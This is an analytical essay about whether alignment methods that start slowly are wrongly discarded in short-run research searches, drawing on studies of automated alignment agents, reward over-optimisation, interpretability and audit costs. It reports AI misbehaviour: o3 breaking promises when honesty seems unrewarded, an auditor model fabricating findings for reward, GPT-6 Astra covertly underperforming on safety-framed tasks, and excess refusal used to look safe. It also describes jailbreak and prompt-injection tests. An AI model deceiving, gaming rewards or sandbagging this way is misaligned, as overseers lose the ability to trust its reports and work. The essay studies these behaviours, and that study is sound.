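### Benefits that need a harder test

A test can be too easy to show what a method does, even on a fully trained model of the right size. For example, when Sam and colleagues used SafeBeam with ordinary harmful requests, the model trained with safety data from the start was the safest. When they kept SafeBeam but added optimised suffixes to the requests, the models that first received safety data 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training resisted significantly better. A team that tested only ordinary requests would have chosen a less robust model, and more training or more seeds would not have revealed the mistake.

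The honesty experiment on o3 contains a similar reversal. When the models believed that the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 9 per cent of cases and the early one in 24 per cent. Anyone who ran only that version would have concluded that further training had made the model more honest. In the other version, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 87 per cent of cases and the early one in 40 per cent, which points to the opposite conclusion.

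Suppose a new method makes the late checkpoint break its promise 15 per cent of the time (an invented figure), whatever it believes about the grader. In the version where honesty is rewarded, the method looks harmful, because the rate rises from 9 to 15 per cent. In the other version, the method cuts the rate from 87 to 15 per cent. Ordinary safety tests are probably closer to the first version, since a capable model can often guess that the people testing it want honesty.

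This also complicates one of OpenAI's more encouraging results. In the midtraining study, alignment scores rose on six of the seven conversational tests as reinforcement learning went on, although none of the training was about safety. The rise could be a real delayed benefit of ordinary training, but a model that had become better at recognising tests and working out what graders want would also score higher. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the things it did not control for.

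A method that looks worse on an easier test doesn't always do better than its rival on a harder one. In the same study, OpenAI tested models on multiple-choice scenarios, then conversations, then agentic tasks in which the model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. The documents about well-behaved AI had a clear advantage in the scenarios. In conversation, both kinds of document produced results at least as good as using none, which OpenAI thinks may be because either kind makes alignment more prominent to the model. On the agentic tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

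A team that used only the multiple-choice questions would have kept a method that did little to improve the behaviour it cared about. So easy tests can lead teams to keep ineffective methods as well as to drop effective ones, and these studies don't show which error is more common.

### Safety training that works quickly

Much alignment training is short. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the supervised stage used about 4 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the number used in earlier training. Chen and colleagues' agents found effective fixes for several kinds of misbehaviour with about half an hour of training per method.

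OpenAI researchers wrote realistic conversations in areas such as health, education and law that put traits like honesty, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. They added a small amount of this material to a realistic reinforcement-learning run and found evidence that the model's behavior also improved in situations the training data didn't cover.

Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 training steps, a run short enough for most research budgets. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 answers. The trained model did better in areas it was not trained on and on separate alignment tests, and was harder to push into bad behaviour by asking it to play a hostile character.

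These methods probably work fast because they teach the model little that is new. Pretraining data contains many examples of honest and helpful behaviour, and a short period of further training can make the model show that behaviour more often. If most good alignment methods work this way, the fourth premise is wrong, and alignment methods may even start faster than methods for raising capability.

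However, fast results may not last. Sam and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that standard alignment training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer, and that harmless fine-tuning or a clever prompt can easily undo its effects. The premise may therefore be more plausible in its narrower form, that methods with deep and lasting effects start more slowly than shallow ones.

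### Methods that start well and fail later

Some alignment methods improve a model at first and then make it worse. The classic case is over-optimisation of a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer and supplies the reward during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while those from the large one rose for a while and then fell.

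For reinforcement learning, they found that the true improvement roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from where it started (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant α sets how quickly the model improves at first, and β how quickly the errors of the reward model catch up with it.

For the method that fails, over-optimisation is the opposite of a slow start. Compared with a steadier competitor, though, it produces an ordinary rank reversal. Suppose one method has α = 1.0 and β = 0.5, and a second, with a more reliable reward model but a weaker initial effect, has α = 0.8 and β = 0.3.

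| Distance from the starting model (d) | True improvement, method that fails later | True improvement, steadier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.59 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.51 |

The curves cross at a distance of about 2.7, which is also where the first method reaches its peak. A team that stops both runs at a distance of 2 will drop the method with the higher peak. This is the right choice if the team plans to deploy a model trained only that far, since the first method is better at that distance. It is a mistake if the team then trains the chosen method for much longer.

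The reward itself can also mislead a developer, even if the ranking doesn't change over time. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. Under two of the rewards they tried, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well.

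Rosu and Wang then switched to a reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing hidden to find. With their best set-up, the auditor improved steadily over three passes through the training data. Its final score for audit quality was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model without this training. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target realism separately. This steady improvement would count as a slow start only if a competing method had been ahead earlier in training.

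### Whether alignment methods are slower than capability methods

None of these studies ran alignment and capability methods side by side to compare how soon each showed its final advantage. They can therefore establish that some safety benefits arrive late, but not that safety benefits arrive later than capability benefits.

Capability research has had similar problems. For example, ADANA started slowly compared with Muon, supervised scores were misleading predictors of reinforcement learning results, and regularisation helped only the larger of two image classifiers.

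There is still reason to expect delayed benefits to cause more trouble for safety than for capabilities, at least where the delay comes from a later stage or a harder test. Researchers can usually test a model's mathematical ability directly, but to test whether it stays honest when lying is advantageous, or keeps refusing after a stranger has fine-tuned it, they must first create those conditions. This is a reason to build better tests, which may take little additional training, but it doesn't show that alignment methods need longer runs.

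The best argument for longer runs is that some faults grow late in training, which mainly affects methods meant to prevent faults. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes chiefly from one o3 run, and researchers saw no such growth when they tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3. Other methods worked within 100 steps or half an hour, which weakens the case for longer runs, although researchers may have found those methods first because they work quickly.

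The narrower form of the premise has only slight support. The benefit of adding safety data during pretraining was sometimes clearest after later fine-tuning, and spreading documents throughout pretraining gave a final result two percentage points better than adding them only late. Adding them late still gave most of the benefit with a tenth of the synthetic data.

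## Whether slow-starting alignment methods are being abandoned

Even if few alignment methods start slowly, research could still be losing the ones that do. The first and fifth premises are that projects drop methods based on early scores and rarely try them again. The most detailed record of such decisions in alignment research comes from the August 2026 Anthropic study that was the basis for the example of the imaginary team with one GPU. In that study, Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the ten failures, which include power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

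In each search, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the leaderboard, wrote up a method, submitted the code to a monitoring model for approval, and trained a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

A half-hour run decided each method's place on the leaderboard, so the first premise is true of this system by design. It is harder to tell how far the premise holds for the rest of alignment research, because few teams publish the runs they abandoned.

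### What a half-hour limit leaves out

The limit also affected which methods the agents tried. Supervised fine-tuning made up 56 per cent of the proposals, and preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, 28 per cent. Reinforcement learning was rare, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit. A method that nobody runs is missing from the results even though no pruning rule has dropped it. This matters because reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning in the o3 experiment, and a half-hour trial can't test a method that has to work throughout such a run.

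The scoring rule could also hurt a method that starts slowly. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap that a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method scored zero if its result on any benchmark was at or below the starting point.

Suppose a search uses three benchmarks. One method closes 15 per cent of the gap on each and scores 15 per cent. A second closes 50, 50 and 1 per cent, which gives a geometric mean of 13.6 per cent, so it ranks lower. If another half hour of training raised its weakest result from 1 to 10 per cent, its score would jump to 29.2 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

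But there is a good reason for the rule. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model is processing), the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a third.

One of the human researchers who contributed ideas to the study had noticed the risk to slow methods. In a proposal for reducing deception, the researcher wrote that "a too-small update scores zero just like a broken one", and so instructed whoever implemented the proposal to continue training at a higher learning rate if the model had barely improved.

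### How the winners held up

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns and another scores the result. According to Anthropic's summary, the searches closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

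This is strong evidence that half an hour is enough to find useful methods for familiar, measurable failures. The methods may have weakened instruction-following, since scores on a test of it fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The winners still passed the study's capability check because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Choosing the wrong method from the top half of the leaderboard may not matter much. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

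| Failure | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A team that discarded the best method and kept an average one would have had almost equally good results. But the comparison covers only four methods for each failure, all trained for half an hour, so it can't show how good a discarded method might have become.

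Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, much of the early benefit faded during such training, so the gains from some of these winning methods might fade too. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

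### A winner that made no clear difference to a production model

An earlier Anthropic study, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a single problem: how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

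Here *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If *teacher* is 60 per cent, *student* is 75 per cent and *ceiling* is 80 per cent, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents worked with models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, chosen partly because each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. Some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test, since the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit.

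The agents' best method also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, and corrects those labels before training. It had scored 0.78 in the small experiments, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking for a one-token choice between two answers was too crude a measure of the model's preferences, and that a better way of asking might make the method work.

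This was a false acceptance, because the method did well in short runs but then failed to help in the full setting. The worry about slow starters is false rejection, where a team drops a method after short runs even though it would have helped. A false acceptance wastes a large run but is discovered, whereas a false rejection stays hidden unless someone tries the dropped method again. No one reported training any of the agents' weaker methods on Sonnet 4.

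The Sonnet 4 result makes false rejections more plausible, because scores from small, short runs didn't carry over. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they missed some good methods. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. Those would be scaling crossovers rather than methods that need more steps.

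The August study had more success with a production model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in a checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agent was optimising directly for that test, and it could change only the data, not the training method. Even so, the result is good evidence that short trials can help with production models.

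### Agents that settle on one method

The agents in the August study proposed a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique the agents had taken from the research literature. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation. The agents proposed about 160 methods per failure, so roughly three for sycophancy and eight for power seeking took a different approach.

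Such convergence can lead to worse results if the agents settle on the wrong kind of method. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted some searches to supervised fine-tuning. The best methods closed 4.5 per cent of the gap when agents could build their own training data, and 6.0 per cent with public data alone. The best result rose to 18.7 per cent when the researchers also allowed a training objective that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, and to 26.4 per cent in an unrestricted search. The search with the worst result had proposed the most methods.

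Giving agents different starting points helped in the earlier study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned each of nine agents a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. These agents kept exploring different approaches, while nine agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, the agents without directions reached almost three times the human score of 0.23, or just under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the agents with directions.

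The August study did not reproduce this benefit. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some teams started with no human idea, some had five agents sharing one idea, and some gave each agent a different idea. The study measured the variety of methods with Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all recent methods belong to one family and 3 bits if eight families are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family. The teams without human ideas had the highest average final score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

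The August comparison is more reliable because each kind of team ran seven times, while the earlier study used one team of each kind. The agents also started from different material, with broad directions in the earlier study and detailed proposals in the later one. In development runs for the earlier study, detailed ideas written in advance had led to much worse results than vague directions. Perhaps a vague direction encourages an agent to keep exploring, while a specific proposal is easy to try once and abandon.

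Chen and colleagues also used a novelty judge, a model that searched the literature and approved a method only if researchers would have found it surprising enough. For both sycophancy and power seeking, the winning methods from searches with this judge were more novel than those from ordinary searches and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri tests, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary winner, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than its ordinary counterpart and barely improved on the untrained model.

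So the ordinary search on power seeking missed a better method because the agents hadn't tried it, even though it did well after the same half hour of training as all the others. The benefit of assigned directions in the earlier study also came from methods that worked in runs of less than two hours. The apparent problem with short training budgets may partly be a lack of variety in what agents propose, which longer runs would not fix.

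On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once preference optimisation performed better. A kind of method that is rare early in a search can therefore become the main one later, but only if it scores well in a half-hour run.

### Ideas that got one attempt

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea and had to write it up without seeing any results. The team implemented each idea, trained it with three random seeds and scored it. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For three of those seven, no idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

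The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, but their score is the best of about 150 attempts. A researcher who could see the first score, adjust the training and try again might have done much better. Chen and colleagues give the same reason why this is not a direct comparison.

The researchers then returned to the human ideas, starting each of 30 new searches from one idea and telling the agents to implement it faithfully and then improve it. These searches did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. We can't tell from this whether the original ideas were good, because the agents didn't have to stick with them. To find out, someone would have to trace how much of each idea survived in the final method.

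Agents can at least give a method a better second chance than a simple rule would, as one did in Athanor. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a method that fails because its gradients explode. An agent could read the training log, correct the settings and run the method again. They base this view on development runs, whose results they did not confirm at full scale.

### Promising methods with bad side effects

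A method can also fail early because of its side effects. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues automatically rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests than before. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 on the combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best method that passed all the checks. It failed because of its refusals, as did 69 of the 73 rejected methods.

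Rejecting such methods is sensible, since refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe, but excessive refusal can sometimes be fixed. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that bypasses all of a model's safeguards. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost by 23.7 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a later version that reduced the additional cost to about 1 per cent and the refusal rate on ordinary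 traffic to 0.05 per cent.

The prototype would probably have failed a check like the one in the August study. It blocked jailbreaks well from the beginning, so it wasn't a slow starter in the usual sense, but its drawbacks only became acceptable later. Anthropic kept working on it because its main result was already good, a reason that doesn't apply to a method whose main result is still poor.

Anthropic is still investing in an automated system for finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the system with the results of bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. We don't know how many other safeguards Anthropic dropped at the prototype stage, so we can't infer from this one success how often persistence works.

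### Dropping a whole research programme

Research leaders also have to decide when to abandon an entire approach. When Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders in 2025, they reasoned that if the technique would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, it should already make something new possible. That assumption puts methods that start slowly at a disadvantage. But without a test like this, a research programme could continue indefinitely without producing anything useful.

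They gave the technique a fair chance. They suspected that it had done badly because its training data contained no real conversations with the chatbot, so they retrained some autoencoders on chat data and fine-tuned others. This closed only about half of the gap to linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. They write that these results alone would not have changed their plans, but other teams had also reported failures. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the apparent successes of autoencoders, such as spotting poor-quality data.

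Later evidence suggests that the technique itself was at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on synthetic data in which the true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. A researcher who looked only at explained variance would have thought they were working well. If anything, sparse autoencoders looked promising at first and disappointed later, which is the opposite of a slow start.

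Smith and colleagues said they might resume the work if someone made progress on its main problems. They also admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

The wider disagreement is about how soon interpretability research should have to prove useful. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would measure progress by results on proxy tasks instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. In reply, Leo Gao's *an ambitious vision for interpretability* argued that the ambitious programme was still making plenty of progress, including simpler and more faithful descriptions of circuits. Gao also argued that a real understanding of the mechanism helps most when several explanations of a model's behaviour fit the evidence. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* took a middle position, agreeing that research needs grounding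 in actual behaviour but arguing that each side misses something.

The change of direction that Lindsey announced at Anthropic in December 2026 had more to do with urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers increasingly need tools for examining what happens inside them. The team also had to investigate incidents in which Claude had misbehaved. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and translating internal activity into text was working better. Favouring work that can help within 18 months still works like a limited training budget, because it disadvantages any approach that needs five years.

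The best candidate for a wrongly abandoned programme is the study of individual neurons. Researchers largely gave it up because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many turned to sparse autoencoders to separate these responses. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the image model that researchers had studied most. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret.

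Cammarata also reports that in preliminary audits of a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90 per cent of the units examined had one main function. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so they aren't directly comparable.

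If Cammarata is right, researchers rejected a good approach too early and then spent years on a technique for solving a problem that hardly existed. Training the original networks for longer would not have corrected the mistake, because the approach needed better architectures and tools. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a generally admiring reply, notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret. It is also unclear whether readable neurons will make models safer.

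### Other reasons for dropping a method

A team might drop an alignment method because it starts slowly, or for other reasons. The table lists five possible explanations and what could change the team's mind in each case.

| Why the method looked bad | What could change the decision |
|---|---|
| It doesn't work | Nothing |
| The test was weak | A better test of the same trained model |
| The researcher misjudged the idea and never ran it | A first run |
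| The agent implemented it badly | A new implementation, trained for the same time |
| It starts slowly | The same code, trained for longer |

Only the last of these supports the argument about early pruning. The single-benchmark experiments are clearly weak tests, and sparse autoencoders probably don't work well enough.

Misjudged ideas may be the most common of the five. In the August study, an agent ranked several candidate methods before each proposal and wrote up only its first choice, so the candidates that never ran could outnumber the 1,601 proposals. There is evidence that AI models are poor at this kind of choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree on 77 per cent. The margin of error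 with so few pairs is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

The experts' choices are an imperfect standard because they are opinions about proposals rather than results. If the experts prefer ideas that promise quick results, an agent that agreed with them perfectly would still reject slow-starting methods.

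An agent may also do worse work when it tests a safety method. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### The missing record of dropped methods

There is no record of anyone later training a dropped alignment method at full length. The available evidence covers only the methods that researchers kept.

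| | Helped in a larger or later test | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Kept after short runs | August winners, on larger models | Label-correction method, on Sonnet 4 |
| Dropped after short runs | No data | No data |

The August study trained every method for half an hour, so it could only find methods that work within that time. Its ten winners prove that good fast methods exist, but they don't show that early pruning is harmless, because the study couldn't measure how many good methods need longer training.

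People who think pruning does serious harm have a similar problem, because their evidence comes from methods that somebody revived, and failed revivals usually go unpublished. Suppose we know of two dropped methods that later turned out to work. Researchers might have retried 100 methods and found that 2 per cent were good, or retried ten and found that 20 per cent were. The published record would look the same in both cases, but a dropped method would be ten times as likely to be valuable in the second.

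Automated research could make this easier to settle. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish only their successes, whereas agents record every failed experiment by default. In the August study, agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and they saved a copy of the code. A researcher could rerun a sample of the methods that lost. This sample would still leave out ideas that agents considered but never wrote up, and reinforcement-learning methods that they avoided because half an hour was too short.

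## What it costs to protect slow starters

A team can rerun discarded methods to check whether dropping them was a mistake, or it can change the search to drop fewer slow starters. Both use compute that could have trained new candidates. The argument's third premise is that extrapolation and hedging do not repair the error of early pruning. Extrapolation helps in familiar settings, so the open question is how much compute hedging requires.

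The successive-halving schedule with 81 candidates and rungs at 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units is a convenient yardstick. If every run restarts from scratch, it uses 405 units, as much as five full runs. The table shows what five remedies would add. (The number of protected places and the length of the later stage are invented.)

| Remedy | Extra training | Slow starters it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the learning-rate schedule before each comparison | 108 units more than resuming saved models | Those that gain most when the rate decays |
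| Making the first comparison at 27 units | 3,969 units | Those that lead by 27 units |
| Training one random discard to the end | 81 units | Any that lead by the end of a full run, if the draw picks them |
| Reserving a place for one dissimilar method up to 27 units | 39 units | Unusual ones that lead by 27 units |
| Putting the last nine candidates through a later stage of 5 units | 45 units | Those that pull ahead in that stage |

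### Longer and later comparisons

Restarting every run at each rung lets the learning rate decay before the comparison, but takes 108 units. It takes less compute to keep the rate constant in the main run, copy the model at each rung, and decay the rate only in the copy. If the decay takes a fifth as many steps as the run so far, the copies at the first four rungs add about 65 units. This protects optimisers that take noisy steps, since they gain most from the decay. It would not have helped cosine decay, which did worse than linear decay in short runs that had already finished.

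Starting the comparisons later is the most direct remedy, but it takes by far the most compute. In the two-curve example, the slow method overtakes the other at 25 units, so the first comparison has to wait until 27. Because all 81 candidates must run that long, the search needs 4,374 units, almost eleven times as many as before. Within the original 405 units, the team could run only seven candidates. If it picks them at random from the 81, the slow method has a 9 per cent chance of being included.

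Testing after a later training stage catches a different kind of delay, and the extra compute depends on how long the stage is and when the team applies it. Running a stage of 5 units on all 81 candidates would double the compute for the search. Saving it for the last nine adds only 11 per cent, but by then the team may have dropped the method that needed the test. If the stage is as short as one pass over a set of school mathematics problems, it makes sense to test every candidate. If it is a long reinforcement-learning run, it is more practical to use a better early measurement, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts.

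None of these changes reveals an advantage that appears only in larger models. Detecting one requires re-testing at new scales or, for choosing data, using proxy models trained with low learning rates.

### Places for random and dissimilar candidates

A team can also exempt a few candidates from the cuts at random. The team doesn't need to know what a slow starter looks like, so this can catch even a network that improves suddenly after a long plateau. But if only one of the 80 discarded candidates is a slow starter, a random draw has a 1 in 80 chance of picking it. If a tenth of them are slow starters, running three at random in full has about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one, and increases the compute for the search by 60 per cent.

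Reserving a place for a method that differs from the others is more likely to work if the slow starter is unusual. In the two-curve example, the slow method is the only one of its kind. Keeping it past the first three cuts takes one extra run at each of 3, 9 and 27 units, which adds 39 units, or about 10 per cent, to the total training. At 27 units the slow method is in the lead. With ten unusual methods to protect, though, the extra training could rise to 390 units, nearly doubling the total for the search.

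The idea of protecting what is different comes from evolutionary computing. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from past and current candidates. A candidate's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and that of its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of past behaviours. This can help in a maze where the route to the exit first leads away from it. A search that rewards simulated robots for getting closer to the exit may settle on ones that run into a dead end beside it. Novelty search soon runs out of new places to reach in the dead end, so it starts to favour robots that go elsewhere.

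Someone has to choose what counts as different. In a maze, it can be the robot's final position. For alignment methods, it could be the type of training or the trained model's behaviour. A poor choice would fill the archive with trivial variations.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses an archive to improve coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing software. Each agent can edit its own code to produce a child. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. The system usually picks high-scoring agents as parents, but it also favours those with few children, so it sometimes picks weaker agents.

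*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent's current score predicts what its descendants will achieve, both in two earlier systems and in the paper's own. For every agent in a finished search, it compares the number the system used to choose parents with the best score among that agent's descendants. The table gives the correlations on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. The correlations give more weight to agents with more test results.

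| System | Basis for choosing parents | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| *Darwin Godel Machine* | Mainly the agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Results from the agent's whole family | 0.78 | 0.63 |

In the two earlier systems, the measure used to choose parents accounts for only 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in the best descendant's score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its children pass 8 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 13 of 20. A scores higher than B, but B and its children together pass 57 per cent of their tests, compared with 43 per cent for A and its children, so the system is more likely to develop B further.

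To keep the comparison fair, Wang, Piękos and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the family's results. The family measure's advantage still depends on how they weight the agents. If every agent has equal weight, the measure's correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, though on Polyglot it rises to 0.87.

Each system had a budget of up to 800 test attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 software tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and SICA's solved 30, though SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. The two-task margin could be luck, but the order was the same on Polyglot, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine also used much less processor time. So an archive can be worth the compute it uses. It saves agents that need further edits, much like the changes that help only in pairs. It does not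 give any agent a longer training run, and a weak agent has to produce children before their results can count in its favour.

Automated research loops usually have no such archive. Safdar and Saadeldin argue that a keep-or-revert rule amounts to greedy hill-climbing, and that their agent preferred small, safe changes more because of this rule than because of its own caution. They propose a separate budget for bold ideas and explicit forks for developing two designs side by side. Neither proposal has been tested in a controlled comparison.

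### What an audit of discarded methods can detect

Training a randomly chosen discard to the end may rescue a good method, but it is more useful for measuring how often the search wrongly drops one. Auditing one discard per search adds 81 units to the search's 405, or 20 per cent. The team counts a discard as wrongly dropped if it beats the search's winner at full length.

If a share p of all discards would win, the chance that n random audits find none of them is (1 − p)^n. After 30 audits without a winner, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 10 per cent. Each search has 80 discards, so a rate of 10 per cent would mean losing eight better methods in every search. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 80, the team needs about 240 audits without a winner, which use as much training as 48 complete searches.

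Luck can also distort the audits. If many discarded runs are about as good as the winner, one may beat it when rerun just because of its random seed. The team should set a minimum margin in advance, also retrain the winner with a new seed, and repeat any surprising result.

In the August 2026 Anthropic study, agents tried 1,601 methods for half an hour each, which took about 800 processor hours. Thirty reruns of a day each would take 720 hours, which looks manageable but is nearly as much as the original searches took. Running 240 such reruns would take 5,760 hours.

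Audits are better suited to comparing error rates, which the argument's fourth premise requires. Suppose a company uses the same pruning rule in its safety and capability research, and wrongly drops 30 per cent of the safety methods and 10 per cent of the capability methods. About 60 audits in each field would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An audit compares each rerun only with the winner of its own search, so the two fields don't need a common score. But if the true rates were 3 and 1 per cent, the company would need more than 750 audits in each field for the same chance.

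The team can combine results from many searches to estimate a rate, but this doesn't help find the one good method that a particular search discarded. The team would have to rerun 40 of that search's 80 discards to have an even chance of finding it.

### Delayed benefits in cancer trials

Cancer researchers face a similar problem with immunotherapies. These drugs help the immune system attack a tumour, which can take months, and during that time patients may do no better than those on standard treatment. Many trials check interim results against a futility rule, which stops the trial if the new drug seems unlikely to prove better. *Robust Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials With Non-proportional Hazards* (2019), guidance from a working group of drug companies, warns that an early check is more likely to trigger this rule when the benefit is delayed.

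The 2013 paper *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology* simulated how a delayed benefit affects drug trials. A three-month delay cut a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real benefit, from 90 to 70 per cent. A futility check halfway through wrongly stopped 1 per cent of trials when the drug worked immediately and 8 per cent when its benefit was delayed by three months.

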